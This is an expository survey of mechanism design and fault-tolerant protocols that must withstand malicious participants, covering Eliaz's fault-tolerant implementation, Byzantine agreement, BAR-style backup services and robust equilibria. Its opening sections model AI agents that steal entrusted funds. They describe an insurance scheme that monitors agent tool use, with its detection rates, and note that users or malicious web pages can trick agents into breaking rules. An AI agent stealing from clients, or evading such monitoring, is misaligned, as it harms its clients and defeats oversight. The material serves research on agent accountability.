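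Reputation is a weak stake if an agent can cheaply replace its identity. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns fees on money its clients entrust to it, but can steal some of that money and start again. A better reputation brings in more business, which makes honesty more valuable but also gives the agent more to steal. They therefore add a deposit proportional to the money entrusted. Leaving aside future earnings and the cost of doing good work, theft pays at some level of business if the deposit is a smaller share of that money than

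$$\frac{\theta-f-\kappa/v}{1-a}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the share the agent can steal, $f$ its fee, $\kappa$ the cost of starting again, $v$ the most money clients would entrust to it, and $a$ the cost of tying up a dollar. If the agent can steal 80% of $1,000, charges 5%, needs $50 to start again and pays 2 cents for each dollar it ties up, the deposit must be about 71%. Locking up that much would cost an honest agent more than a quarter of its fee. The calculation also assumes that the agent wants money. An agent that wanted to do damage might give up its deposit willingly.

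In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the agent's provider, the company that runs it, puts up the deposit. In their example, the provider promises that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It deposits 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, and a user who proves a violation receives 0.1 ether. The system records what the agent does with its tools and stores digital fingerprints of the record, so that any alteration can be detected. A user who complains must post a bond, which goes to the provider if an independent verifier finds no violation. If the provider doesn't produce the record within three days, the user wins.

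Hua and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of those that did not. Better records of what users had authorised raised these figures to 79.8% and 7.4%. With the original records, the system caught more than 90% of successful attacks in one set of tasks, but only 16% to 19% of the runs in which customer-service agents broke their rules.

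A lower detection rate requires a larger payout. If a provider gains $100 from a violation, the payout needed to deter it must exceed $157 at a detection rate of 63.6% and $613 at 16.3%, even if users always complain. Larger payouts also make false alarms more expensive for honest providers. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplied her address. The system wrongly reported a violation because the address wasn't on the approved list.

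A malicious user can also trick an agent into breaking a promise and then collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever a user tells it. Outsiders can manipulate agents too, for example through a malicious web page, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that a blockchain cannot determine by itself whether this happened. For a user who knows a reliable trick, the griefing factor is infinite, because he gets his bond back and makes a profit.

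The deposit gives the provider a reason to build a careful agent, but it influences the agent's own choices only if the agent cares about the provider's money. A malicious provider can also get its whole deposit back by triggering violations in its own sessions before real users complain. Hua and colleagues reply that this would be public and the provider would lose its reputation. By Gatta and colleagues' reasoning, losing its reputation matters little to a provider that can easily return under a new name.

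## Choice rules that survive a limited number of malicious participants

Fines and deposits do little to stop a participant who does not mind losing money. A planner can instead look for rules under which a few such participants cannot change the outcome, whatever they do. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, works out when such rules exist. He assumes that at most $k$ of the $n$ participants are "faulty", meaning they may do anything. The planner and the other participants know $k$, but they don't know who the faulty participants are, how many there are or what they will do.

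Eliaz is mainly interested in people who make mistakes, but he points out that the same assumptions fit malicious agents who want to stop the planner from getting the right outcome, and people with a motive that the mechanism leaves out. His example of such a motive comes from the Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. By his account, Arab citizens preferred Barak but stayed home to punish him for mistreating them. Anyone who knew only how they ranked the two candidates would have called staying home a mistake.

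### Honesty when others may misbehave

Suppose the planner proposes an action to each participant. In a fault-tolerant equilibrium, following the proposal is best for each participant even if up to $k$ of the others do something else. Let $g$ be the rule that turns actions into an outcome, and let $a^*$ be the proposed actions. Then $a^*$ is a fault-tolerant equilibrium if

$$g(a_i^*,\,a_M,\,a_R^*)\;\succsim_i\;g(a_i,\,a_M,\,a_R^*)$$

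for every participant $i$, every alternative action $a_i$, every group $M$ of at most $k$ others, and everything that group might do, $a_M$. Here $R$ is everyone else, and $\succsim_i$ means that $i$ likes the first outcome at least as much as the second.

When $k=0$, $M$ is empty and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When $k=n-1$, $M$ can contain everyone except $i$, so the proposed action must be a dominant strategy. For values in between, a participant does not need beliefs about who is faulty or what they will do, but she must trust that the rest will follow the proposal.

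### Protecting the outcome as well

This guarantees only incentive safety. For example, honest bidding in a second-price auction is a fault-tolerant equilibrium for every $k$, but a single faulty bidder can take the item by overbidding.

Eliaz therefore adds a requirement about outcomes. A choice rule $f$ lists the acceptable outcomes $f(p)$ for each profile $p$ of the participants' preferences. A mechanism implements $f$ fault-tolerantly if its fault-tolerant equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes in $f(p)$, and if changing the actions of up to $k$ participants in any such equilibrium never leads to an outcome outside $f(p)$.

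If $f$ accepts only one outcome for each profile, malicious participants can't change the outcome, so honest participants' payoffs are protected too. If $f$ accepts several, malicious participants may be able to choose the one that the others like least. A related concept, the $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium, separately requires that faulty players cannot hurt the rest. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) notes that Eliaz does not require this.

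The outcomes the planner considers acceptable also depend on the malicious participants' ordinary preferences. Eliaz assumes that everyone has such preferences over the outcomes, that the others know them, and that only the wish to do harm is hidden.

### Which choice rules qualify

Suppose three people rank the options $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the planner accepts any option that somebody ranks first. Person 1 prefers $a$ to $b$, the other two prefer $b$ to $a$, and everyone puts $c$ last, so the planner accepts both $a$ and $b$. If person 1 starts to prefer $b$, the planner should no longer accept $a$. But nobody else's preferences have changed, so the mechanism would have to drop $a$ based only on what person 1 reports, and person 1 may be faulty.

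Eliaz's main condition, $k$-monotonicity, excludes such rules. Suppose $f$ accepts an outcome $c$ under preferences $p$ but not under $p'$. Then there must be another outcome $b$ and a group of at least $k+1$ participants who all like $c$ at least as much as $b$ under $p$, and at least one of them must prefer $b$ to $c$ under $p'$. A group of that size always includes a non-faulty participant. With $k=0$, this is the condition Eric Maskin had already found necessary for implementing a rule in Nash equilibrium.

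The other condition, no veto power, says that if at least $n-1$ participants consider an outcome best, $f$ must accept it. Eliaz proves that a planner can implement any $k$-monotonic rule with no veto power if there are at least three participants and

$$k<\frac n2-1 .$$

Tolerating one faulty participant therefore requires at least five participants in total, and tolerating two requires at least seven. A group of 100 can tolerate up to 48 faulty participants.

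Every rule that a planner can implement in this way must satisfy a weaker condition, weak $k$-monotonicity. Whenever $f$ accepts an outcome under $p$ that it does not accept under $p'$, there must again be an outcome $b$ and a group of $k+1$ participants, but each member may compare $b$ with a different outcome that $f$ accepts under $p$. Each member must like their own comparison outcome at least as much as $b$ under $p$, and one of them must prefer $b$ to their own comparison outcome under $p'$. If $f$ always accepts exactly one outcome, the two conditions are the same.

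Dictatorship fails even the weaker condition for any positive $k$, since the dictator could be faulty. Another rule gives traders what they would buy and sell at market-clearing prices if nobody could plan to buy more than exists. This rule is $k$-monotonic for every $k$ below $n$.

### How the mechanism works

Eliaz proves the theorem by building a mechanism. Each participant reports everybody's preferences, proposes an outcome and names a whole number. The planner then applies these rules:

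1. If at least $n-k$ participants report the same preferences and propose the same outcome, and $f$ accepts that outcome for those preferences, the planner chooses it.
2. If exactly $n-k-1$ participants agree in this way, the planner still chooses their outcome unless the other $k+1$ all make the same counter-proposal. The counter-proposal wins only if, by the majority's account of preferences, none of those $k+1$ would like it better.
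3. In all other cases, whoever named the highest number chooses the outcome.

When everyone else tells the truth, $k$ malicious participants cannot change the outcome, because the remaining $n-k$ still agree and the first rule applies. An honest participant could trigger the second rule by joining them. But because the majority is reporting her true preferences, she could only help bring about outcomes she does not prefer.

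The second rule prevents a shared lie from being an equilibrium. Suppose everyone reports the same false preferences, and this produces an outcome that $f$ does not accept for the true ones. By $k$-monotonicity, there are $k+1$ participants who could make a valid counter-proposal that one of them truly prefers. If the other $k$ happened to propose it, she would want to join them. Lying is therefore not her best action against every possible fault, so the false agreement is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium.

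The third rule removes equilibria in which people disagree, because anyone unhappy with the outcome can name a higher number. That leaves cases where at least $n-1$ participants already have an outcome they consider best, and the no-veto-power condition makes those outcomes acceptable. A real institution with this rule is hard to imagine. Eliaz calls the mechanism abstract and designs simpler ones for particular problems.

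The limit on $k$ ensures that the $n-k-1$ participants in the second rule outnumber the $k+1$ who challenge them. With four participants and $k=1$, two could report one thing and two another, leaving the planner with no majority to follow. This shows why Eliaz's mechanism needs the limit, but it doesn't prove that every mechanism does.

### One apartment and five applicants

One of the simpler mechanisms gives a single item to the person who values it most, without charging anyone. Suppose five applicants, A to E, want an apartment, and all of them know that A values it most. Each would most like to have it herself, would next prefer that A have it, and would rather it stayed empty than went to anyone else.

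Each applicant names the person who should get the apartment. With $k=1$, anyone named by at least four of the five gets it. If exactly three name the same person, that person gets it unless the other two both name the same person outside their pair. In that case, the person those two named gets it. If fewer than three agree, the apartment normally stays empty, but an applicant can still get it by naming herself and correctly listing her supporters, provided that no other group of supporters has an equal claim.

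The table shows what happens when everyone names A except the applicants in the first column.

| Who departs | Whom they name | Who gets the apartment |
|---|---|---|
| E | B | A |
| A | B | A |
| D and E | E | A |
| D and E | B | B |

If D is honest and learns that E will name B, D could produce the outcome in the last row by naming B too. But she prefers that A get the apartment, so she has no reason to. D and E also can't win it for themselves, because the pair must name an outsider. The mechanism fails if D and E are both malicious, but the planner allowed for only one malicious applicant.

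If the rule ignored the minority altogether, all five could agree on B, and no applicant would have a reason to switch to A even if one other applicant had done so. Under Eliaz's rule, D would have a reason to switch, because D and that other applicant could together get the apartment for A.

### The trouble with agreeing on the wrong person

It is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium for all five applicants to name B. If each applicant is sure that the other four will name B, she can't change the result alone and may as well name B too. Eliaz acknowledges this problem but argues that such an agreement is fragile, because each participant would have to know exactly what the others expect faulty participants to do, while the fault-tolerant equilibrium requires no such predictions. This is a plausible claim about how people behave, but the theorem does not establish it.

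It also means that the planner must set $k$ neither too low nor too high. Setting it too low lets D and E win together. But if the planner allows for one faulty applicant and the applicants know there are none, nothing rules out the agreement on B. Eliaz notes that a mechanism designed for $k$ faulty participants may not work for $k-1$, and leaves open whether one mechanism could work for every number up to $k$.

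Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe Implementation*, show that the problem can lie in the choice rule itself, whatever mechanism the planner uses. Eliaz had stated that a planner who can implement a rule fault-tolerantly can also implement it in ordinary Nash equilibrium. Their counterexample is a rule for three people that a planner can implement with $k=1$ but not with $k=0$, because expecting a fault removes a bad equilibrium. The example works once two swapped payoffs are corrected. It also tolerates one faulty participant among three, which is more than Eliaz's theorem guarantees.

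Gavan and Penta keep ordinary Nash equilibrium and require every equilibrium to give an outcome the planner wants. They also let the planner specify a second, usually longer, list of outcomes that are tolerable after up to $k$ participants have departed from equilibrium. If the planner wants one particular outcome in each situation and will tolerate nothing else, only a rule that always picks the same outcome can meet these requirements. In the apartment example, this is because no single person could ever change the result, so agreeing on B would be as stable as agreeing on A, whoever values the apartment most.

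To eliminate the bad equilibria, the planner therefore has to let departures do some damage. Gavan and Penta's mechanism for allocating a single item works for any $k$ below $n/2$, so two of five applicants could be malicious. The planner must be willing to leave the item unallocated or let it go to at least one wrong person. Under their rules, a single applicant who names somebody other than the agreed winner always takes the item away from that winner. Their mechanism prevents everyone from agreeing on B, which may happen under Eliaz's, but it lets one malicious applicant deprive A of the apartment, which Eliaz's does not.

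Even a modest limit on which outcomes are tolerable after a departure can be impossible to meet. Gavan and Penta consider a planner who wants to ensure that nobody gets their least preferred outcome after a departure. No mechanism can guarantee this if people may have any preferences and there are at least as many people as outcomes, because every outcome might be somebody's least preferred one.

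### Mechanisms that gain from mistakes

Eliaz tries to make departures from equilibrium harmless, whereas Othman and Sandholm, in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, look for mechanisms that produce better outcomes because of them. They call a mechanism manipulation-optimal if it does as well as the best truthful mechanism when every agent lies as skilfully as possible, and better whenever any agent fails to do so.

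In their example, a company has to choose between a team of friends and a team of people who are not friends. The manager gets 1 from a team without friends, plus 3 if the company chooses the kind of team he particularly wants. The personnel director gets 2 from a team of friends. The company wants the highest total.

| What the manager wants | Total with a team of friends | Total with a team without friends |
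|---|---|---|
| Friends | 5 | 1 |
| No friends | 2 | 4 |
| No particular preference | 2 | 1 |

A manager with no particular preference still gets 1 from a team without friends and nothing from a team of friends. If the company gave him a team of friends, he would claim to want a team without them. The best truthful mechanism therefore gives him a team without friends, and the total is 1.

Othman and Sandholm's mechanism instead gives a team of friends to a manager who says he has no preference. He can still lie, but only by naming a team in which no two members are friends, which can be extremely hard to find in a large company. The total is 1, as before, if he succeeds and 2 if he fails, so the company cannot lose by giving him the chance to lie.

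This works for only one kind of liar per participant. Suppose the manager could be one of two types, each with its own best lie. If the first type tells the second type's lie by mistake, he is no better off, so the company can gain only if the second lie is better for everything else it cares about. For the company to gain from the opposite mistake, the first lie would have to be better for those same things, and both cannot be true. Othman and Sandholm also find that no such mechanism exists in dominant strategies when the participants are alike, the rules treat them alike and the only aim is to maximise their total payoff.

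The benefit does not extend to malicious managers, because Othman and Sandholm assume that a manager will tell the truth whenever doing so is the manager's best option. A malicious manager who wants a team of friends can ask for the opposite and reduce the total from 5 to 1. The company can gain from a selfish manager's incompetence under this mechanism, but the mechanism protects against sabotage no better than the truthful one.

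### Private information and networks

Eliaz's results depend on participants knowing one another's preferences. The five applicants can correct a false claim about who values the apartment most because they all know the answer. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction usually don't know one another's values, so if one of them lies about hers, nobody else can contradict her.

Doghmi and Ziad (2007), in *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies*, allow people who trade goods they own to have some private information. They adapt $k$-monotonicity to participants who are uncertain about the true situation, and prove a similar theorem with the same limit on $k$. But the theorem also requires that any $k$ participants could work out the true situation by pooling their information. With $k=1$, every participant must already know the true situation, so the theorem allows private information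 only when $k$ is at least 2. Even then, nobody can have a secret that the others could not work out together. Doghmi and Ziad leave open the case where participants have such secrets, as they usually do in an auction.

Eliaz's planner must also collect every report and apply the rules faithfully. Some mechanisms can withstand faults with a planner that does less. The planner may be just one computer on a network where the participants' own machines do part of the work, or it may act only as a bank.

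## Protocols that run without a trusted centre

Without a planner, participants have to run the mechanism themselves by sending each other messages. A malicious participant can then tell different neighbours different things or stop replying halfway through, which a bidder who submits one sealed bid to one auctioneer cannot do.

Three companies that want to negotiate could hire an auditing firm to act as the centre. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern point out in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that this is harder on the internet, where groups that want to work together keep changing and may not find anyone they all trust.

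### The one-third limit

The most basic task is to agree on one decision. Researchers now also set this task to groups of language models. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, though some of them may be traitors. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of reaching agreement if and only if they make up more than two thirds of the total, so a group of $n$ can tolerate $t$ traitors only if $t<n/3$.

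To see why three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, A and B, who then tell each other what they heard. A loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander, and two loyal lieutenants must take the same action as each other even if the commander is a traitor.

Suppose the commander tells A to attack, and B tells A that the commander said to retreat. Either B is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and A cannot tell which. If B is lying, the commander is loyal and A must attack, so A has to attack in either case. By the same reasoning, B has to retreat if the commander tells him to retreat and A reports an order to attack. A treacherous commander can therefore order A to attack and B to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will do different things. Further messages do not help, because a traitor can keep answering just as a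 loyal general with the other order would.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants now counts three orders, one from the commander and two that his colleagues report, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so it has a majority whatever the traitor reports. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants report honestly, so they count the same three orders and reach the same decision.

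Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already found this limit for computers in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, when engineers generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them. They also found that digital signatures reduce the number needed from $3t+1$ to $2t+1$, so three are enough if messages are signed. B can no longer invent an order from the commander, and if the commander signs two different orders, A and B can prove it by showing each other the signed orders.

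The limit also depends on what faulty participants can do and how quickly messages arrive. Halpern describes a protocol for soldiers who may crash (stop sending messages) but never lie. For $t+1$ rounds, each soldier repeats everything he has heard to everyone else, and at the end he attacks if he has heard of anybody who wanted to. If this news first reaches him in the last round, it has passed through $t+1$ different soldiers. Since at most $t$ soldiers crash, at least one of these never does and has told everyone. The protocol therefore works whatever share of the soldiers may crash.

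Deterministic protocols also need messages to arrive on schedule. If messages can take arbitrarily long, these protocols cannot guarantee agreement even when only one agent might crash, because the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. Randomised protocols can still reach agreement with a probability as close to certainty as the designer likes.

### Adding self-interest

These results assume that loyal generals follow the protocol, but participants who pay for their own bandwidth may not. *A Theory of BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, shows what can go wrong in a standard broadcast protocol by Dolev and Strong. In that protocol, each machine signs any new value it receives and forwards it to every machine that has not yet signed it.

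Suppose there are ten machines and up to three are malicious. A machine that has seen only the leader's signature is supposed to forward the value to eight others. Forwarding it to three would be enough, because those three and the leader make four machines, and at least one of them is not malicious and will send the value to all the others. So any one owner can send five fewer messages without affecting the result. But if all the owners do this, malicious machines can make agreement fail every time.

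A protocol for such a group must withstand both selfish and malicious participants. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern define this in three steps. Let $\sigma$ be the strategies the protocol prescribes, and let $u_i(\sigma)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff when everyone follows them.

The strategies are $k$-resilient if no group of up to $k$ players can deviate together in a way that makes every member of the group better off. With $k=1$, this is Nash equilibrium. They are $t$-immune if nothing that up to $t$ players do can lower anybody else's payoff:

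$$u_i(\sigma_{-T},\tau_T)\;\ge\;u_i(\sigma)$$

for every group $T$ of at most $t$ players, everything that group might do, $\tau_T$, and every player $i$ outside it. The notation $\sigma_{-T}$ means that everyone outside $T$ follows the protocol.

A $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium is $t$-immune and also stays $k$-resilient whatever the malicious players do. For any separate groups $K$ and $T$ of at most $k$ and $t$ players, there must be no joint plan $\tau$ for which

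$$u_i(\tau_{K\cup T},\,\sigma_{-(K\cup T)})\;>\;u_i(\tau_T,\,\sigma_{-T})$$

for every $i$ in $K$. The rational players therefore cannot all gain by deviating, even with the malicious players' help.

Resilience extends incentive safety to groups, and immunity adds the payoff safety that Eliaz's fault-tolerant equilibrium lacks. Neither ensures that the outcome is right. Wong, Levy and colleagues point out in *Regret Freedom Isn't Free* that a protocol is $t$-immune if everyone's payoff is already so low that no attack could reduce it.

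The definition also lets members of a coalition talk to each other, which can destroy an equilibrium. Suppose player 3 can pass and receive 1, or guess player 1's secret bit and receive 5 if right and $-5$ if wrong. A blind guess averages zero, so player 3 passes. Suppose also that player 1 is equally likely to receive the same payoff as player 3 or a payoff of 1. Revealing the bit to player 3 then raises player 1's average payoff from 1 to 3.

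### How large the group must be

Byzantine agreement is easy with a trusted mediator, because everyone can send her their preference and she can send back the majority's choice (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018, *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*). If a game has a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium with a mediator, the number of players and the tools they have determine whether they can get the same results just by talking to each other.

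One such tool is a punishment strategy, which leaves the deviators worse off than they would have been in equilibrium if all but $k+t$ players use it. Another is a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. A public-key infrastructure gives everyone a reliable list of the keys needed to check each other's signatures.

| Group size $n$ must exceed | Punishment strategy | Other requirements | Result |
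|---|---|---|---|
| $3k+3t$ | not needed | none | exact, in a fixed time |
| $2k+3t$ | needed | known payoffs | exact, in a finite time on average |
| $2k+2t$ | not needed | known payoffs, broadcast | approximate |
| $k+3t$ | optional, saves time | known payoffs, cryptography | approximate |
| $k+t$ | optional, saves time | known payoffs, cryptography, public-key infrastructure | approximate |

In an approximate result, a player may gain by deviating, but by at most $\epsilon$, which the designer can make as small as she likes. The cryptographic results also assume that players have limited computing power. If nobody is selfish, $k=0$ and the first row reduces to the one-third limit.

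For a group of ten, the thresholds allow the following numbers of colluding rational players.

| Tools | 1 malicious | 2 malicious | 3 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Punishment strategy | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Broadcast | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cryptography | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cryptography and public-key infrastructure | 8 | 7 | 6 |

An entry of 1 covers players who are selfish but do not collude. An entry of 0 means the group can withstand the malicious players only if everyone else follows the protocol without needing an incentive. A group of ten with three malicious members therefore needs either a broadcast channel or a public-key infrastructure if the other members are selfish.

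The large numbers in the bottom row can make the protocol slower. No punishment strategy can exist if $n$ is at most $2k+t$, which in this group means five or more colluders alongside one malicious player. The protocol's running time then depends on $\epsilon$, and with the known method, making the possible gain ten times smaller can take ten times as long.

A malicious player often counts more toward the limit than a rational one, because the threat of punishment can deter only the rational one. The proof that $2k+3t$ is a real limit treats a rational player as a Byzantine player that tries to avoid detection.

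The second row has no fixed time limit because a punishment works only if there is still time to carry it out. Suppose three players hold parts of a secret bit, and any two parts reveal it. Each player then names a value for the bit. A player who is wrong gets $-3$, and a player who is right gets 1 if the others are also right, or 2 if somebody else is wrong. With a mediator, everyone sends in their part and learns the bit. If one player withholds his part, the mediator tells everyone the bit is 0, and he has to guess. He then gets at most $-0.5$ on average, compared with 1 if he cooperates.

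Without the mediator, any protocol with a known last round fails. At some point one player is about to learn the bit from the others' messages, and another can send her a false message while still learning the bit himself. By then it is too late to punish him. The protocol therefore has to use randomness so that nobody can be sure which round is the last.

These limits are worst cases. For each one, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern show that some game needs a larger group, but other games may work with fewer players.

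If messages can take arbitrarily long, the group must have more than $4(k+t)$ players instead of more than $3(k+t)$. Abraham and colleagues prove that any group this large can replace the mediator, and Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that in general no smaller group can. With two colluders and one malicious player, the minimum rises from 10 to 13. In a group of 13, three players might never answer, so a player can safely wait for only ten sets of messages, counting her own. The three missing players may be honest but slow, and three of the ten she has heard from may be deviating.

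A group that accepts a small chance of error can have as few as $3(k+t)+1$ players. A punishment strategy also helps if players can leave instructions, like a will, to be carried out if the conversation never ends. A player who is still waiting for a message can then punish whoever failed to send it. If payoffs are also known, a group of more than $3k+4t$ players can get an exact result.

Blockchain designers still use these definitions. *SNARE* (2026) requires a protocol to tolerate some number of malicious validators when everyone else obeys, and also a larger mixture of malicious and rational ones. *STAKE* (2026) works as long as $k+t<2n/3$, whereas an earlier protocol, Solidus, needed $k+t<n/3$. In a network of 90 validators, *STAKE* therefore tolerates up to 59 deviators, and Solidus up to 29. *STAKE* gives the malicious validators' deposits to rational members who betray the coalition.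 If bribery is possible, however, malicious validators have more power to buy rational ones' loyalty when they make up a larger share of the network.

### A backup service for selfish users

Aiyer and colleagues built a working system on similar principles, called BAR-B, in which people store encrypted backups on each other's computers. They intended it for 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations.

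BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when they would gain by deviating, while rational ones deviate only if they gain by it. The service tolerates up to $f$ Byzantine machines among at least $3f+2$ and assumes that everyone else is rational, so it does not depend on altruists. It still needs a trusted authority, but only to admit members, so that nobody can join under many names.

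The design has three levels:

- At the bottom is a replicated state machine. All the computers keep the same record and carry out the same commands in the same order, so that together they act like one reliable computer.
- The middle level assigns jobs to individual computers. If all of them did everything, 100 members would need 10 gigabytes to back up 100 megabytes.
- The top level runs the backup service. It defines valid requests and answers, and decides how to punish members who break the rules.

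At the bottom level, members take turns proposing commands. The others either all adopt the proposal or all record that the sender was too slow. Taking turns gives every owner a reason to help, because each will need the others' help later. The sender takes no part in deciding whether it was too slow, because its owner would want the proposal adopted, so the protocol needs $3f+2$ machines instead of the usual $3f+1$.

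Silence is the hardest behaviour to punish because an outsider cannot tell who is at fault, as with missing votes on a blockchain. Aiyer and colleagues avoid having to decide who is at fault by having each machine keep a queue of messages for every other machine. While a machine is waiting for a message from another, it sends that one nothing more.

Suppose three of 11 machines may be malicious, and a sender needs replies from seven of the other ten. If the sender's owner saves bandwidth by not messaging one honest machine, that machine will not reply, and the three malicious ones may not either. That would leave only six replies, so the proposal would fail. An owner who values the backup far more than the bandwidth will not take this risk.

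The protocol also discourages false excuses. When a machine reports that a proposal never arrived, the report is at least as long as the proposal it would otherwise have to pass on, so lying saves no bandwidth. A machine whose timeout messages arrive much too early or too late has to send an extra "penance" message to everyone except the member who reported it. If at least $f+1$ members list a machine as unresponsive, the others stop dealing with it too, so the $f$ malicious machines cannot get a member excluded on their own.

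At the middle level, a member can send a request through the state machine, where everyone can see whether the answer arrives in time. This is slow, so the member first records only a summary of the request and then contacts the other machine directly. If it gets no answer, it has to send the full request by the slower route. That would use more of both machines' resources, so the other machine usually answers directly. Storing a 2-megabyte file this way took 40% less time and a fifth of the traffic.

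At the top level, a machine that accepts a file signs a receipt. If it later returns the wrong data, the receipt and the machine's signed reply prove the violation, and the other members expel it. The owner can still recover the file because the software splits each file into redundant pieces and can rebuild it if some are lost.

On 11 machines, the service stored 100 megabytes in 219 seconds and retrieved them in 90. Recovery after the loss of a disk took just under six minutes. The owner could recover the data even if three machines failed. The state machine took less than 60 milliseconds per decision with five machines and 175 with 23. An earlier protocol, which assumes that all working machines follow it, took 15 milliseconds on slower hardware. Aiyer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to digital signatures.

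No machine misbehaved in most of these tests, so the timings show how much time the protection adds, not how well it works. The argument that selfish owners will follow the protocol rests on a proof that none can gain by deviating alone. It assumes that owners will obey when they have nothing to gain by deviating. The mildly spiteful participants that Aradhye and colleagues study would instead deviate whenever they could harm others without hurting themselves, so the designer would have to count them as malicious.

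### When every message costs something

Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational owners expect the malicious machines to do as much harm as they can. A $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium requires more, because following the protocol must be best whatever the malicious players do. Wong and colleagues prove that no useful protocol can meet this requirement if members have to communicate, messages cost something and the service can survive at least one failure. Under those conditions, the only possible equilibria give nobody any benefit from the service.

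The proof starts from the fact that somebody has to send a message before hearing from anyone else. If the recipient has crashed, the sender would have done better to save the resources used to send the message. Since she cannot prove that she sent it, nobody else would have treated her differently if she hadn't. Sending the message was therefore not her best action against every possible failure.

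This is consistent with the thresholds in the table, which assume that sending messages does not reduce an agent's payoff. Clement and colleagues, who proved a similar result, also show that Dolev and Strong's protocol is $(k,t)$-robust under the same assumption.

Knowing more about the malicious members helps little. If the other members knew who the malicious ones were but not what they would do, they would have to cut off all contact with them. Even that is not an equilibrium if contact might bring a benefit that outweighs the effort of sending a message. If the others knew that the malicious members would crash at the start but not who they were, there would still be no useful equilibrium.

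The sender in the proof would gain only by saving one message, so the argument does not rule out an approximate equilibrium in which people ignore such small savings. But designers cannot always count on people to ignore them. In Dolev and Strong's protocol, agreement fails if everyone makes savings of this kind.

### Best responses to expected failures

Wong and colleagues suggest that following a protocol need only be rational members' best response to the failures they expect. This condition covers only rational members' reasons for cooperating. The protocol must still work no matter what up to $t$ malicious members do.

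One version assumes that members expect the worst, as Aiyer and colleagues do. In a maximin equilibrium, no coalition of up to $k$ members can improve its worst-case payoffs by deviating. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which $n$ members repeatedly decide whether to send each other messages. Sending or receiving a message costs $\gamma$, and a member gains $b$ in any round in which at least $n-t-1$ others send her one. Each member keeps writing to everyone who has always written back, but stops writing to anyone once more than $t$ members have ignored her. This is an equilibrium if

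$$\frac{b}{\gamma}\;\ge\;\max\left(\frac{1+\delta^2}{\delta^2}(n-1),\;\frac{t+k}{1-\delta}+1\right),$$

where $\delta$ is how much a member values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. With ten members, two of them malicious, coalitions of up to two and $\delta=0.9$, the benefit has to be at least 41 times the cost of a message.

This approach can fail if members are less pessimistic. In the 11-machine backup service, an owner who believed that at most two machines were malicious could avoid messaging one member and still count on seven replies. That owner would have no incentive to message everyone, even though the service could still tolerate three malicious machines.

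Another version lets members weigh failures by how likely they are. Wong and colleagues give an example where members expect exactly $t$ others to be faulty and each faulty one to crash with some probability in every round. The same strategy is then an equilibrium if the benefit is large enough. With a crash probability of 10% and the other numbers unchanged, however, their condition requires a benefit about 18,000 times the cost of a message. A member who skips a message may go unpunished unless both faulty members have already crashed, and the proof allows only a 1% chance of that. Wong and colleagues chose simple bounds over tight ones, so a smaller benefit may be enough.

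A designer can also let selfish members deviate from the protocol, within limits. In Aiyer and colleagues' service, altruists do no more than selfish members, so the system gains nothing from their goodwill. Martin's *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (2007) presents a broadcast protocol that gives more of the work to members who report that their computers are idle. Nobody can check these reports, so a selfish member may always claim to be busy.

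Martin therefore specifies a set of acceptable behaviours that includes this lie. A selfish owner must always have a best choice within the set, and the broadcast must work whichever behaviour in the set each owner chooses. Altruists who admit to being idle take work off busy machines. The broadcast still works without altruists, as long as the group has at least three more members than the number of malicious ones it must tolerate.

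## Combining reports when some reporters want a wrong answer

An agreement protocol can give every honest member of a group the same list of reports, but some of those reports may be false, and the group still needs a rule for turning the list into one answer. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Byzantine Game Theory* that such problems are often as hard with a trusted centre as without one. Studying them is simpler with a centre that collects the reports and applies the rule honestly.

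### Medians and trimmed averages

Suppose five people estimate a quantity and report 10, 11, 12, 13 and 1,000. The mean is 209.2 and the median is 12. The fifth person can move the mean to any value she likes. For example, she can make it 500 by reporting 2,454. She can't push the median above 12 on her own, however large her report.

The median always stays within the range of the honest reports when most reporters are honest. Suppose there are an odd number $n$ of reports, of which at most $(n-1)/2$ are malicious. At least $(n+1)/2$ reports are at or below the median, so at least one of them is honest. By the same count, at least one honest report is at or above the median, so the median lies between two honest reports. Computer scientists call this property honest-range validity.

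The guarantee is weak when honest people disagree. If three honest people report 10, 11 and 50, two malicious ones can each report 1,000 and move the median from 11 to 50.

A trimmed average drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest reports and takes the mean of the rest. It also stays within the range of the honest reports if at most $k$ reporters are malicious. Any false report that survives the trimming has at least $k$ reports above it, and at most $k-1$ of those are malicious, so at least one honest report is higher. By the same argument, at least one honest report is lower.

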